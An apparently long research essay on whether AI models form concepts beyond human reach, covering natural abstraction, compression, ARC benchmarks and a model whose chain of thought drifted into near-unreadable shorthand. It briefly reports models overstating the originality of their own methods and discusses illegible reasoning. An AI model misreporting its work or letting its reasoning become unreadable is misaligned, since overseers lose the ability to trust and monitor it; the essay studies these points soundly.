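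The post adopts John Maxwell's distinction between a strong and a weaker version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, there is one natural set of concepts. In the weaker version, the world allows a limited range of concepts, small enough that a model with many concepts will probably have ours among them. The weaker version is easier to reconcile with history. Polynesian sailors, for example, navigated with concepts that modern sailors would find hard to follow, yet both groups reached the islands they were aiming for.

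### When one learner's concepts determine another's

*Natural Latents* (2025) turns part of this into a theorem about two learners who make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables. It addresses when one learner can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the other learner's variable could work out this one.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two batches of 1,000. Two properties of a variable matter here:

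- Mediation: once you know the variable, neither batch tells you anything more about the other. The coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, has this property.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from either batch alone. The bias has this property approximately, since 1,000 tosses usually settle it to within about three percentage points. Whether the 17th toss came up heads does not, because only the first batch contains the answer.

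Suppose that Ann's variable is redundant, meaning she can calculate it from either batch alone, and that Bob's mediates, meaning the two batches are independent given his variable. Then, given Bob's variable, Ann's must be independent of itself. Only a quantity that cannot vary is independent of itself, so Bob's variable fixes the value of Ann's. A natural latent is a variable with both properties, so if Ann and Bob each have one for the same batches, each variable determines the other. The conclusion holds approximately if the properties do.

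This elegant result doesn't settle whether people can follow a superhuman model. It assumes that the two learners make the same predictions, but in the disputed cases the model predicts better than any person. People may also have no concept that mediates between the relevant observations. Even if they do, the function that converts their concept into the model's could be far too long for anyone to learn.

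### Evidence for and against convergence

Interpretability researchers have found the same features in different image networks, and the same circuits, the groups of connected units that compute those features. CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects images with text, has a unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider". *Natural Latents* adds that people can communicate through language, which they could hardly do if one person's concepts were unrelated to another's.

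But these networks all learned from photographs and text that people made, so they might agree because of that shared source, even if other sets of concepts would describe the world equally well. Features such as edges and curves are also efficient ways to describe almost any image, so agreement about them is weak evidence about higher-level concepts.

Differences between people count against the strong version. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. An AI differs from a person far more than two people differ from each other. These differences don't count against the weaker version, since a sociologist can learn the abstractions economists use.

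Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* suggests that this difference comes from the training data. People see solid objects move, and their ancestors had to recognize predators quickly to survive, but the classifiers are trained only on still pictures. If this explanation is right, networks trained on video should rely more on shape.

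Adversarial examples are harder to explain away. These are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network mislabels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a paper that the post discusses, argues that networks make these mistakes because they use real patterns in the images that people don't notice. For the paper, researchers processed a set of images so that only such patterns were useful for predicting the labels. Networks with different architectures still performed well on test images after training on this set. So different networks can learn the same features without learning human ones, as we would expect if the third claim were true and the second false.

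The post again attributes the result to the data and predicts that richer data will bring the features closer to human ones. The patterns are also poor abstractions of the objects in the pictures, because a change too small to see can destroy them. Still, they show that a feature can be useful and widely shared among machines even though people don't perceive it.

### Search without new vocabulary

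The missing-ability argument is about what happens while a model works on a problem. Asvin G.'s essay *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (2025, first titled *The Second Machine Turn*) describes problem-solving as a mixture of prior knowledge and local search, the calculation one does on the problem at hand. That is enough in chess, where a strong player has learned which kinds of move are promising and calculates what follows from them, and no single position requires a concept that doesn't exist yet. Mathematics sometimes also requires learning from the search that one's vocabulary is inadequate, and changing it.

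For example, 31 dominoes cannot cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure, because one failure doesn't rule out the next arrangement. The proof is that every domino covers one dark and one light square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Better guesses about where to put the dominoes would not have produced this argument, because a list of placements doesn't include the squares' colours.

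Leonhard Euler made the same kind of change when he considered whether anyone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. A walker who enters a piece of land partway through the walk must also leave it, which uses up bridges in pairs, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number (five, three, three and three), so the walk was impossible. The number of bridges at a place is now called its degree, and it can be used to answer the same question for any city.

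AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, uses a network to suggest promising moves. Training on finished games changes the network, but the network does not change during a game. Asvin G. argues that language models' concepts are likewise fixed during any one episode of reasoning, and that the models therefore cannot take Euler's step.

That inference doesn't seem to follow, because a model can write new text as it reasons even though its weights are fixed. Asvin G. defines an explicit concept as one that adds new moves to the language of a problem. A model that defines "degree" in its chain of thought, as Euler could in writing, and then counts the places with odd degree has added such a move without changing any weights. Lean also lets users introduce new definitions, so a model working in Lean isn't limited to an existing vocabulary.

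The remaining part of the argument concerns fluency. Someone who works with a new concept for months learns to apply it without thinking, as students of graph theory now do with degree. A model must keep the definition in its text and work from that until developers train it again. This may make long projects harder, but one has to read what models write to check whether they write down useful new definitions.

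### A definition that mathematicians would use

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that language models understand things as deeply as people do, has discussed the possible milestone of a model solving a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people find compelling and useful. He pointed out that a weak version of this is easy. A short script could print definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". Given 1,000 properties, it would print 999,000 definitions in which P and Q differ. Some would probably be both new and useful, but the script could not identify which ones.

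Benson-Tilsen would be impressed if a model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature, which mathematicians use throughout geometry. He would be more impressed if a model produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often, in a field that needed them. He has since said that models may well partially form some new concepts, and that this would not much change his overall view. The milestone is therefore closer to a rate of producing good concepts than to a single discovery, which makes it more informative but harder to recognise.

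*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, applies a similar standard to that summer's mathematical results. It sorts them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. A model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, with ideas from algebraic number theory. The essay suggests that an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look, which in this report's terms makes the model's advantage one of breadth.

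The essay found no case in which an AI had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but predicted that this would change "sooner rather than later". By October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz was saying that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A construction used in one proof is not yet a framework that others build on, but it is no longer clear that the essay's two kinds of result cover every case.

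### Reused ideas in research

Studies of AI research outside pure mathematics give the missing-ability argument some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports six models' results on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

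A month earlier, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) had tested invention more directly. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to devise a new way of training models that would match the gains from a recent human invention neither had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of those gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none. Both models described their methods as more original than they were.

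However, a lack of ideas can't fully explain these failures, because newer models whose training data probably included the human method also fell short of it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) likewise found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which 35 laboratories let AI agents run studies and review one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Most of the experiments involved fairly small language models so that other agents could check every result by running code, and this may have left little room for new theory.

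*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answered without a reasoning stage kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. Without prompting, no model proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty, so raters like these might well rate a new concept lower because it is unfamiliar.

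Reusing old ideas can also be enough to beat experts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tested it on benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. We would expect this performance from a system that quickly recombines ideas from a wide literature, when a program can score its attempts.

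These studies all measure the novelty or success of ideas, which is different from forming concepts. A researcher can build an original training method entirely from old concepts, and a new concept can go almost unnoticed, as Cayley's abstract groups did in 1854.

### Whether recombination can create a concept

People who expect more from models reply that people make new concepts by combining existing ones. Asvin G.'s essay contains a good example, though used there for another purpose. Chemists already knew that elements have atomic weights and that some elements behave alike. Dmitri Mendeleev combined the two ideas in a table ordered by weight, with similar elements in the same column. From a gap in the table, he predicted an unknown element's weight, density and chemical behaviour, which he could not have done from either idea alone. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875, and it matched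 his predictions closely.

The definition of a group also consists of familiar parts. In Lean, one can expand any definition until only primitive symbols remain. If "recombination" covers every arrangement of existing parts, all of mathematics is recombination, and the claim that models only recombine rules nothing out. The claim has content only if it means that models fail to find a particular kind of combination, such as one that shortens many arguments at once.

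Defenders of the reply add that exceptional people may differ from others mainly in having better building blocks and searching through them more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen thinks comparing adults hides what matters, since nearly every child has the ability in question and uses it to construct a picture of the world. He may be right, but Lupyan and colleagues would point out that children receive many of their abstractions ready-made through words. It is hard to say how much a child invents without separating those abstractions from the ones the child constructs.

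A model that only recombines human concepts could still produce something people can't grasp. The thirty-measurement diagnostic rule, for example, would contain only measurements that doctors know, yet the whole rule would be beyond a doctor's grasp. To conclude that people can learn whatever models build from human concepts, one must also assume that useful combinations can be broken into pieces small enough to teach.

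### What the rival view predicts

If models seem to use human concepts because they inherited them from human text, then models trained mainly on text should have the most human-like concepts. Less human-like concepts should appear in systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, and perhaps in models after very long reinforcement learning. Inheritance alone gives no reason to expect the concepts of such systems to become more like ours.

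If convergence holds, separately trained models should agree more with one another and with people as they gain ability and broader data. On the falling stretch of Olah's curve, they would instead move away from people, though they might still agree with one another. Researchers who compare models only with other models could therefore mistake one outcome for the other.

If models cannot form concepts while they work, they should succeed mostly where existing tools are sufficient and make less progress in fields that need a new framework. The definitions in their proofs should mostly be standard ones or small variations on them, and mathematicians should rarely adopt any others. Models should also do badly on tests that withhold a known concept from training and check whether they can reinvent it.

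The recombination view also implies that a model's advantage comes largely from search and memory, and should shrink when researchers cut its computing time. An advantage that comes from a better concept should mostly survive the cut, and another system given the concept should gain the advantage too. But training can turn the results of long searches into quick judgements, as it does in AlphaGo, so an advantage from search could also survive the cut.

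If a model produced a new definition that mathematicians learned and used in their own proofs, this would count heavily against the missing-ability argument, but it would not support the strong view.

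## Whether better compression shows better abstraction

Predicting text well and compressing it well are the same skill. A model that compresses text better than people can might have found better concepts than ours, or it might just remember more. We can't tell which from the size of the compressed file, so researchers have also studied how models group words and tested them on puzzles that each depend on a rule.

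### From predictions to bits

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to send a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. It requires the sender and receiver to have the same model. Suppose both already have the words "It is going to", and the next three tokens are "rain", "again" and "tomorrow".

1. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible next token, each as long as that token's probability. The model gives "rain" a probability of 1/2, and its segment runs from 0 to 1/2.
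2. The sender divides that segment in the same way, using the model's predictions for what follows "rain". The model gives "again" 1/4, and its share is the second quarter, from 1/8 to 1/4.
3. The model gives "tomorrow" 1/8, and its share is the last eighth of the new segment, from 15/64 to 16/64.

In binary, the numbers in this last segment are the ones that begin 0.001111, so the sender transmits 001111. The receiver makes the same divisions and finds the tokens whose segments contain that number. The message takes six bits: one for "rain", two for "again" and three for "tomorrow". A weaker model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/8 would have needed ten bits.

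For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length as

Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training a language model reduces this sum. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the conversion also works in reverse, so a file compressor can be used to predict text. One adds each candidate word to the text and measures how much the compressed file grows. Growth of 3 bits corresponds to a probability of 1/8.

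The same paper found that language models were competitive with standard compressors on images and audio, which they had never trained on. The models probably picked up repetition and gradual change, which occur in almost any data. It seems unlikely that they had concepts of faces or melodies in those formats.

The total number of bits saved is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned new concepts, because most of the saving can come from things nobody would call an abstraction. Suppose a model learns a deep new concept that matters for one token in 10,000, and that raises the token's probability from 1/16 to 1/2. This saves 3 bits. If the model also learns common phrases slightly better, so that every token's probability rises by 0.7% (from 0.5 to 0.5035, for example), it saves about 100 bits over the same 10,000 tokens.

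### People and models at the guessing game

Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next character of a text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that language models train on essentially the same task. Shannon's results suggested that extra context stops helping much after about 100 characters. Models find structure over longer distances than that, though they learn it only gradually.

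In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people played the game with tokens. They read random passages from the web, guessed the most likely next token, and saw the right one after each guess. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who played for roughly five hours stayed close to the average.

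Tokens are an awkward unit for people, and the gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and gave odds on which one was real. They did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, partly because people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

Yet people wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, including in details that readers don't care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage at prediction may reflect more stored knowledge, and that a good predictor can still plan badly. So models were better than people at compressing text even though there was little reason to think the models had deeper concepts.

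This creates a problem for Olah's curve, which Shlegeris and colleagues mention. If capability on the curve means skill at prediction, models passed human level with GPT-2, and their concepts should have started becoming alien then. That seems implausible, so the curve needs a different measure of capability.

Some evidence suggests that models' extra skill at prediction comes from something people don't do. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models got better at prediction, their probabilities at first matched reading times more closely, but after a certain point the match got worse. The paper notes that models' short-term and long-term memory may far exceed people's, which could explain the mismatch even if the models have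 no new concepts.

### What a model keeps of what it reads

Arithmetic coding recovers a text exactly, but a model's internal representation of the text keeps only part of it. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, a paper from Princeton and the AI company Cohere for the ICLR conference, measured how efficiently models choose what to keep. They used mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. With X for the preceding text, Z for the model's representation and Y for the text that follows, they defined

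optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

The ratio divides the information a representation holds about what comes next by the information it holds about the past. It equals 1 if the representation keeps only what helps prediction.

An older theory of neural networks predicts that a network first gathers information that helps it predict, then discards the parts of its input that don't help. Conklin and colleagues found this pattern in language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. A version with 1 billion weights went through the first phase but compressed little afterwards. Many other open models also ended training close to the optimal line.

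They then compared 47 models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Performance correlated with the ratio (0.52) but hardly at all with the amount of information about what comes next (0.08). It correlated most strongly with information about which answers people prefer (0.76). So more efficient compression goes with better performance, although better training data might improve both.

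The ratio measures how much of the stored information is useful for prediction, so a high ratio doesn't by itself show deep abstraction. Suppose a forecaster's notes contain 4 bits about today's weather, and 3 of them help to predict tomorrow's. Deleting the useless bit raises the ratio from 3/4 to 1 without improving the forecast. Notes with only one useful bit would also score 1. Conklin and colleagues also estimated information only for runs of one to four tokens, because longer runs recur too rarely. The concept of a group, which links arguments pages apart, would barely show up in such estimates.

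The models also clustered around the same point on the line. This doesn't necessarily support the convergence argument, because two models can keep different information even when they keep the same amount.

### Whether a tighter category is a better one

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models' categories directly with people's. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated things like how good an example of furniture a chair is. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, from more than 40 models. They then grouped items with similar embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

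The clusters broadly matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which learns by filling in gaps in text, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Better next-token predictors therefore didn't necessarily have more human-like categories.

Models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the embedding of "robin" to be closer to that of "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. However, this tests the geometry of the embeddings rather than what the model can do with them, and a chatbot might answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

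To compare how well people and models balance compression against meaning, Shani and colleagues calculated

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the category's centre)

The first term is the number of bits you learn about which item X is from knowing its category C. If eight animals form two categories of four, knowing the category halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit. A single category of eight gives 0 bits, and eight categories of one give 3. The second term, weighted by β (1 here), measures how spread out the members of each category are in the embeddings. A lower total means a more efficient set of categories.

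The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models' categories are more statistically efficient, while people's looser categories support flexible reasoning.

Part of this result comes from the method, because k-means chooses clusters to make the spread within them small. People formed their categories without using any model's embeddings, so we should expect those categories to fit the embeddings less tightly.

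The larger problem is that a category doesn't have to be tight to be useful. A whale looks and lives more like a shark than like a bat, but from grouping it with the bat you can infer that it breathes air and feeds its young milk. The mathematical concept of a group would score very badly on this measure, since remainders, rotations of a square and rearrangements of cards have almost nothing in common on the surface. The measure penalises abstractions that connect very different things, which are often the most valuable ones.

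Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This is compatible with *Learning is Forgetting*, which measured how models process running text rather than how their embeddings sort a list of nouns. So a claim about "better compression" has to specify what is being compressed and how compression is measured.

### Right answers and intended rules

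Puzzles can test whether a model has found a rule that works on new cases. The best-known are in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet built the puzzles from ideas he thought were close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry.

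A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule, so members of Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute also asked for the rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles, each based on an idea such as "inside and outside". The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with people from an earlier study. They sorted the stated rules into intended ones, unintended ones that still fitted the examples, and wrong ones.

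With the grids written out as text, o3 got up to 77% right and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those had been unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than it looks.

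In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave a different answer on the test grid, so the answer counted as wrong. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as mismatched with the intended ones, not as incorrect. But a valid, unfamiliar abstraction still counts as an error when a test is scored against the intended human rule.

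Whether the intended rule is simpler than a shortcut depends on the language used to describe them, as with any description length. People saw coloured pictures, in which "top" is obvious and colours have no order, while the models saw tables of digits, in which sorting by value is natural. People given the digits might take the same shortcuts, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Their results do undermine the inference they target, that a high score shows human-like abstraction.

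Scores can also understate how well a model abstracts. When the models received the puzzles as images and could run code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but got only 29% of the grids right, which means it often failed to apply a rule it had identified.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 such puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. This reduces the problem of lucky shortcuts because a rule that works by accident on one test grid is likely to fail on another, as long as the grids vary in the right ways. The best of the open models they tested got 63.5% of the grids right. If its errors were spread randomly across the grids, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles. The best model actually did so in just under 24%, so the models seem to have found a working rule for some puzzles and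 not for others.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations clustered puzzles more by what happened to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, than by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". A person assigned the puzzles to the intended concepts with 97% accuracy, but chose from the benchmark's list of 16, so we don't know how people would group them without the list. The models' grouping differs from the designers', but people can still understand it, because recolouring and removal are familiar to everyone.

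### Scores at the ceiling

The strongest models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original ARC and 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% and 93.8%. Smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's competition winner, which can run offline, scored 91.25% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Last year's winner scored 24.03%.

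These results count against the claim that models cannot work out unfamiliar rules. They cannot show abstraction beyond human capacity, because people designed each puzzle around a rule that people can find.

ARC-AGI-3 gives models more room to surpass people. It consists of small games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses a human baseline from about 500 members of the public. In the more generous of two set-ups, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

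Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. This is a small case of conceptual compression, and ARC Prize staff could explain what the notes meant.

It is harder to say how much of Astra's efficiency came from better concepts. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. Such a large gain from a change in memory suggests that memory accounts for much of the performance. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, also with its earlier reasoning available.

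### Learning a rule from feedback

Psychologists have a simpler way to study how people form concepts. They show a person a few shapes, ask which ones are "wudsy", reveal the answer, and repeat with new shapes until the person works out what the word means. It might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a text version of this task. They compared the models with people and with a Bayesian program that starts with logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not", and searches for the combination that best explains the answers so far.

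The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that people were right 93.2% of the time in the last quarter of the trials on rules built from "and", "or" and "not". GPT-4 was right 90.8% of the time, and Gemma-7B, a small open model, 96.9%. The models did worse on rules that required comparing an object with the others in its set.

When GPT-4 had to state its rule first, its labels agreed with that rule 96.3% of the time for the simpler rules. But it found the exact rule in only 44.1% of cases, against 82.4% for the Bayesian program, which had the advantage of starting with the right operators. For the harder rules, GPT-4 tended to write long chains of "and" and "or".

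Such a chain fails on cases it doesn't list. For example, "the same shape as a yellow object" could be written as "a circle when there is a yellow circle, or a triangle when there is a yellow triangle, or a square when there is a yellow square". The two versions always agree when there are only three shapes, but if someone adds a star, only the shorter one still works. So a new kind of case can distinguish an abstraction from a list, even if the abstraction isn't the one the researcher had in mind.

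In another experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on some of the human answers and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses, more than the Bayesian program did, and its accuracy tended to rise and fall at the same points in the task as theirs. This fits the view that models and people form similar concepts, but the extra training was meant to make the model resemble people. The models are also older and the concepts very simple, so the result is weak evidence about what the strongest models do in mathematics.

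### A test without a human answer key

Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues designed SuperARC, a test that doesn't depend on human rules. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil objects that ARC requires a system to behave like a person, and that doing so doesn't necessarily make the system intelligent. SuperARC instead uses algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity and randomness. In this theory, a sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence prints it. An ideal system would find the structure in every sequence that isn't random and could use it to predict how the sequence continues.

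For example, one program could print the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 by squaring whole numbers, and another could print it from a stored list. Both reproduce the data, but only the first could compress a longer sequence or predict that 36 comes next. A computer can run each program, check its output and measure its length, without anyone deciding which rule a person would have chosen.

Zenil's team tested models on abstraction, on inverse problems (working out what produced the data), and on predicting and generating short sequences. The models did poorly as problems of the same type became more complex, and newer versions did worse than earlier ones. Zenil concludes that models patch together things they have seen before, and that developers have optimised them for human-centred tests.

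Those conclusions are stronger than the results support. People also do worse as problems get more complex. Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction, so a model could outperform every person and still not meet that definition. The interview dates from June 2026, before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

A test like this still depends on some human choices. Its designers have to choose a programming language and a way to approximate Kolmogorov complexity, and both choices can affect the scores. The researchers also have a stake in the result. Zenil has long argued that pattern matching must be combined with symbolic computation, and the team proposes such a hybrid method as a rival to language models. Still, Zenil admits to being surprised by how far pure language models have come.

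Suppose a model did have a useful concept that people lack. The tests would register it in very different ways:

| Test | Likely effect of the new concept |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Saves some bits, but perhaps too few to notice |
| Clusters of word embeddings | Lowers agreement with human categories, and increases the spread if it connects dissimilar things |
| ConceptARC | Produces a wrong grid wherever it disagrees with the intended rule |
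| Rule learning with feedback | Produces wrong labels until the feedback rules it out |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Reduces the number of actions |
| SuperARC | Counts in the model's favour if it gives a shorter program or a better prediction |

ARC-AGI-3 and SuperARC are the most likely to reward such a concept, but neither can show that it is beyond human reach. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, and a person might learn a rule from a short program even if nobody would have thought of the rule.

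## Whether unreadable reasoning is a sign of higher abstraction

GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games were terse, but people could explain what they meant. Other models have written reasoning that is much harder to follow, and some readers suspect that it contains concepts people lack. The best-known case comes from Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a long report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both products run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has added safeguards.

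### A card game in shorthand

Anthropic used other models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that, in a few reinforcement learning tasks, long chains of thought had filled with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The most extreme example was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most of Mythos 5's long attempts at it began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. In the affected tasks, the model usually returned to normal prose shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

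Anthropic doesn't name the puzzle, but it is almost certainly the solitaire game FreeCell. According to *The Day an AI Invented Its Own Language*, a post on the software company NashTech's blog, readers worked this out by asking Claude Sonnet to decode the text. In FreeCell, all 52 cards lie face up in eight columns, and the player tries to sort them into suits. Cards within a column go in descending order and alternating colours. A few free cells can each hold one card temporarily.

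Much of the transcript is readable with these rules in mind:

- The labels t1 to t8 are the columns, so "K♣→t2" moves the king of clubs to column 2. (NashTech takes t2 for a free cell, but the model writes "cell" when it means one.)
- A card that is "celled" is in a free cell, and it "drains" when it leaves. Three cards make the cells "FULL", so this version has three cells instead of the usual four.
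- The "9♥-window" appears to be the part of the game during which the nine of hearts has to stay in a cell.
- The "chunk-cap" is the number of cards the player can move together.
- A skull marks a dead end.

The moves are legal. For instance, "7♣→8♥" puts a black seven on a red eight. But the notation is looser than NashTech suggests. In one chain of arrows, each step points to what must happen before it, and in another, each step points to its purpose.

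### Two explanations of the shorthand

Enthusiastic readers compared this to mathematicians noticing that several fields were all studying groups. In their view, the model had identified the objects in its problem and the operations they allow, and had made a language for planning with them. The hard part of such work is noticing a structure that doesn't yet have a name. If a model can do that for a card game, it might also do it for a scientific problem.

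A more modest explanation is that the model was abbreviating to save space, which can be useful without involving a new idea. Developers often limit or penalise long chains of thought because they cost more to run, and this rewards abbreviation. NashTech estimates that a move takes about ten tokens in plain English and six in the model's notation. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* leans towards this explanation, calling the transcript "more compression than 'language'".

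However, saving space can't explain everything in the transcript. The model puts hyphens between most of its words, adds rows of skulls, swears in German and ends one passage with a long scream. Anthropic's account of the transcript gives no cause for the style.

Reasoning from other models suggests that some shorthand is imitation. In puzzles about events named after animals, DeepSeek's V3.2 model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, but would have taken 89 with the names written out. Some DeepSeek reasoning switches briefly into Chinese, and at least one phrase contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake among people who type Chinese by its sound. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error, and perhaps the shorthand too, from people's hurried notes.

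### The difference between a notation and a concept

A notation adds abstraction if it gives one name to a class of situations and supports rules that hold for the whole class. Chess players write "Nf3" for moving a knight to the square f3, which only shortens the description of one move. They also call any position a "fork" if one piece attacks two others. The opponent can usually save only one of the two, and a player who knows the concept doesn't have to work this out each time.

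One way to tell shorthand from an abstraction is to take the name away. A chess record written without "Nf3" is longer but contains the same moves. A player who lacks "fork" and the rule that goes with it, however, has to check the opponent's replies one by one. Sometimes a notation also brings a concept with it. Decimal numerals, for example, have a rule for carrying that is the same in every column, and Roman numerals have no such rule.

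By this criterion, "K♣" and "celled" are only abbreviations. The chunk-cap is a concept, because it depends on the number of empty cells and not on the particular cards. With k empty cells and no empty column, a player can move k + 1 cards by parking k of them and then bringing them back. The transcript correctly gives a cap of 1 when the cells are full. Human FreeCell players also know this rule.

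The window is the most interesting case. It applies to any card that spends time in a cell, and it supports a simple rule: at no point can more windows overlap than there are cells. Suppose a plan keeps four cards in cells during these moves:

| Card | Enters the cell | Leaves the cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | Move 3 | Move 10 |
| Second | Move 5 | Move 12 |
| Third | Move 8 | Move 15 |
| Fourth | Move 9 | Move 11 |

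All four windows include move 9, so the plan fails with three cells, whatever the other cards do.

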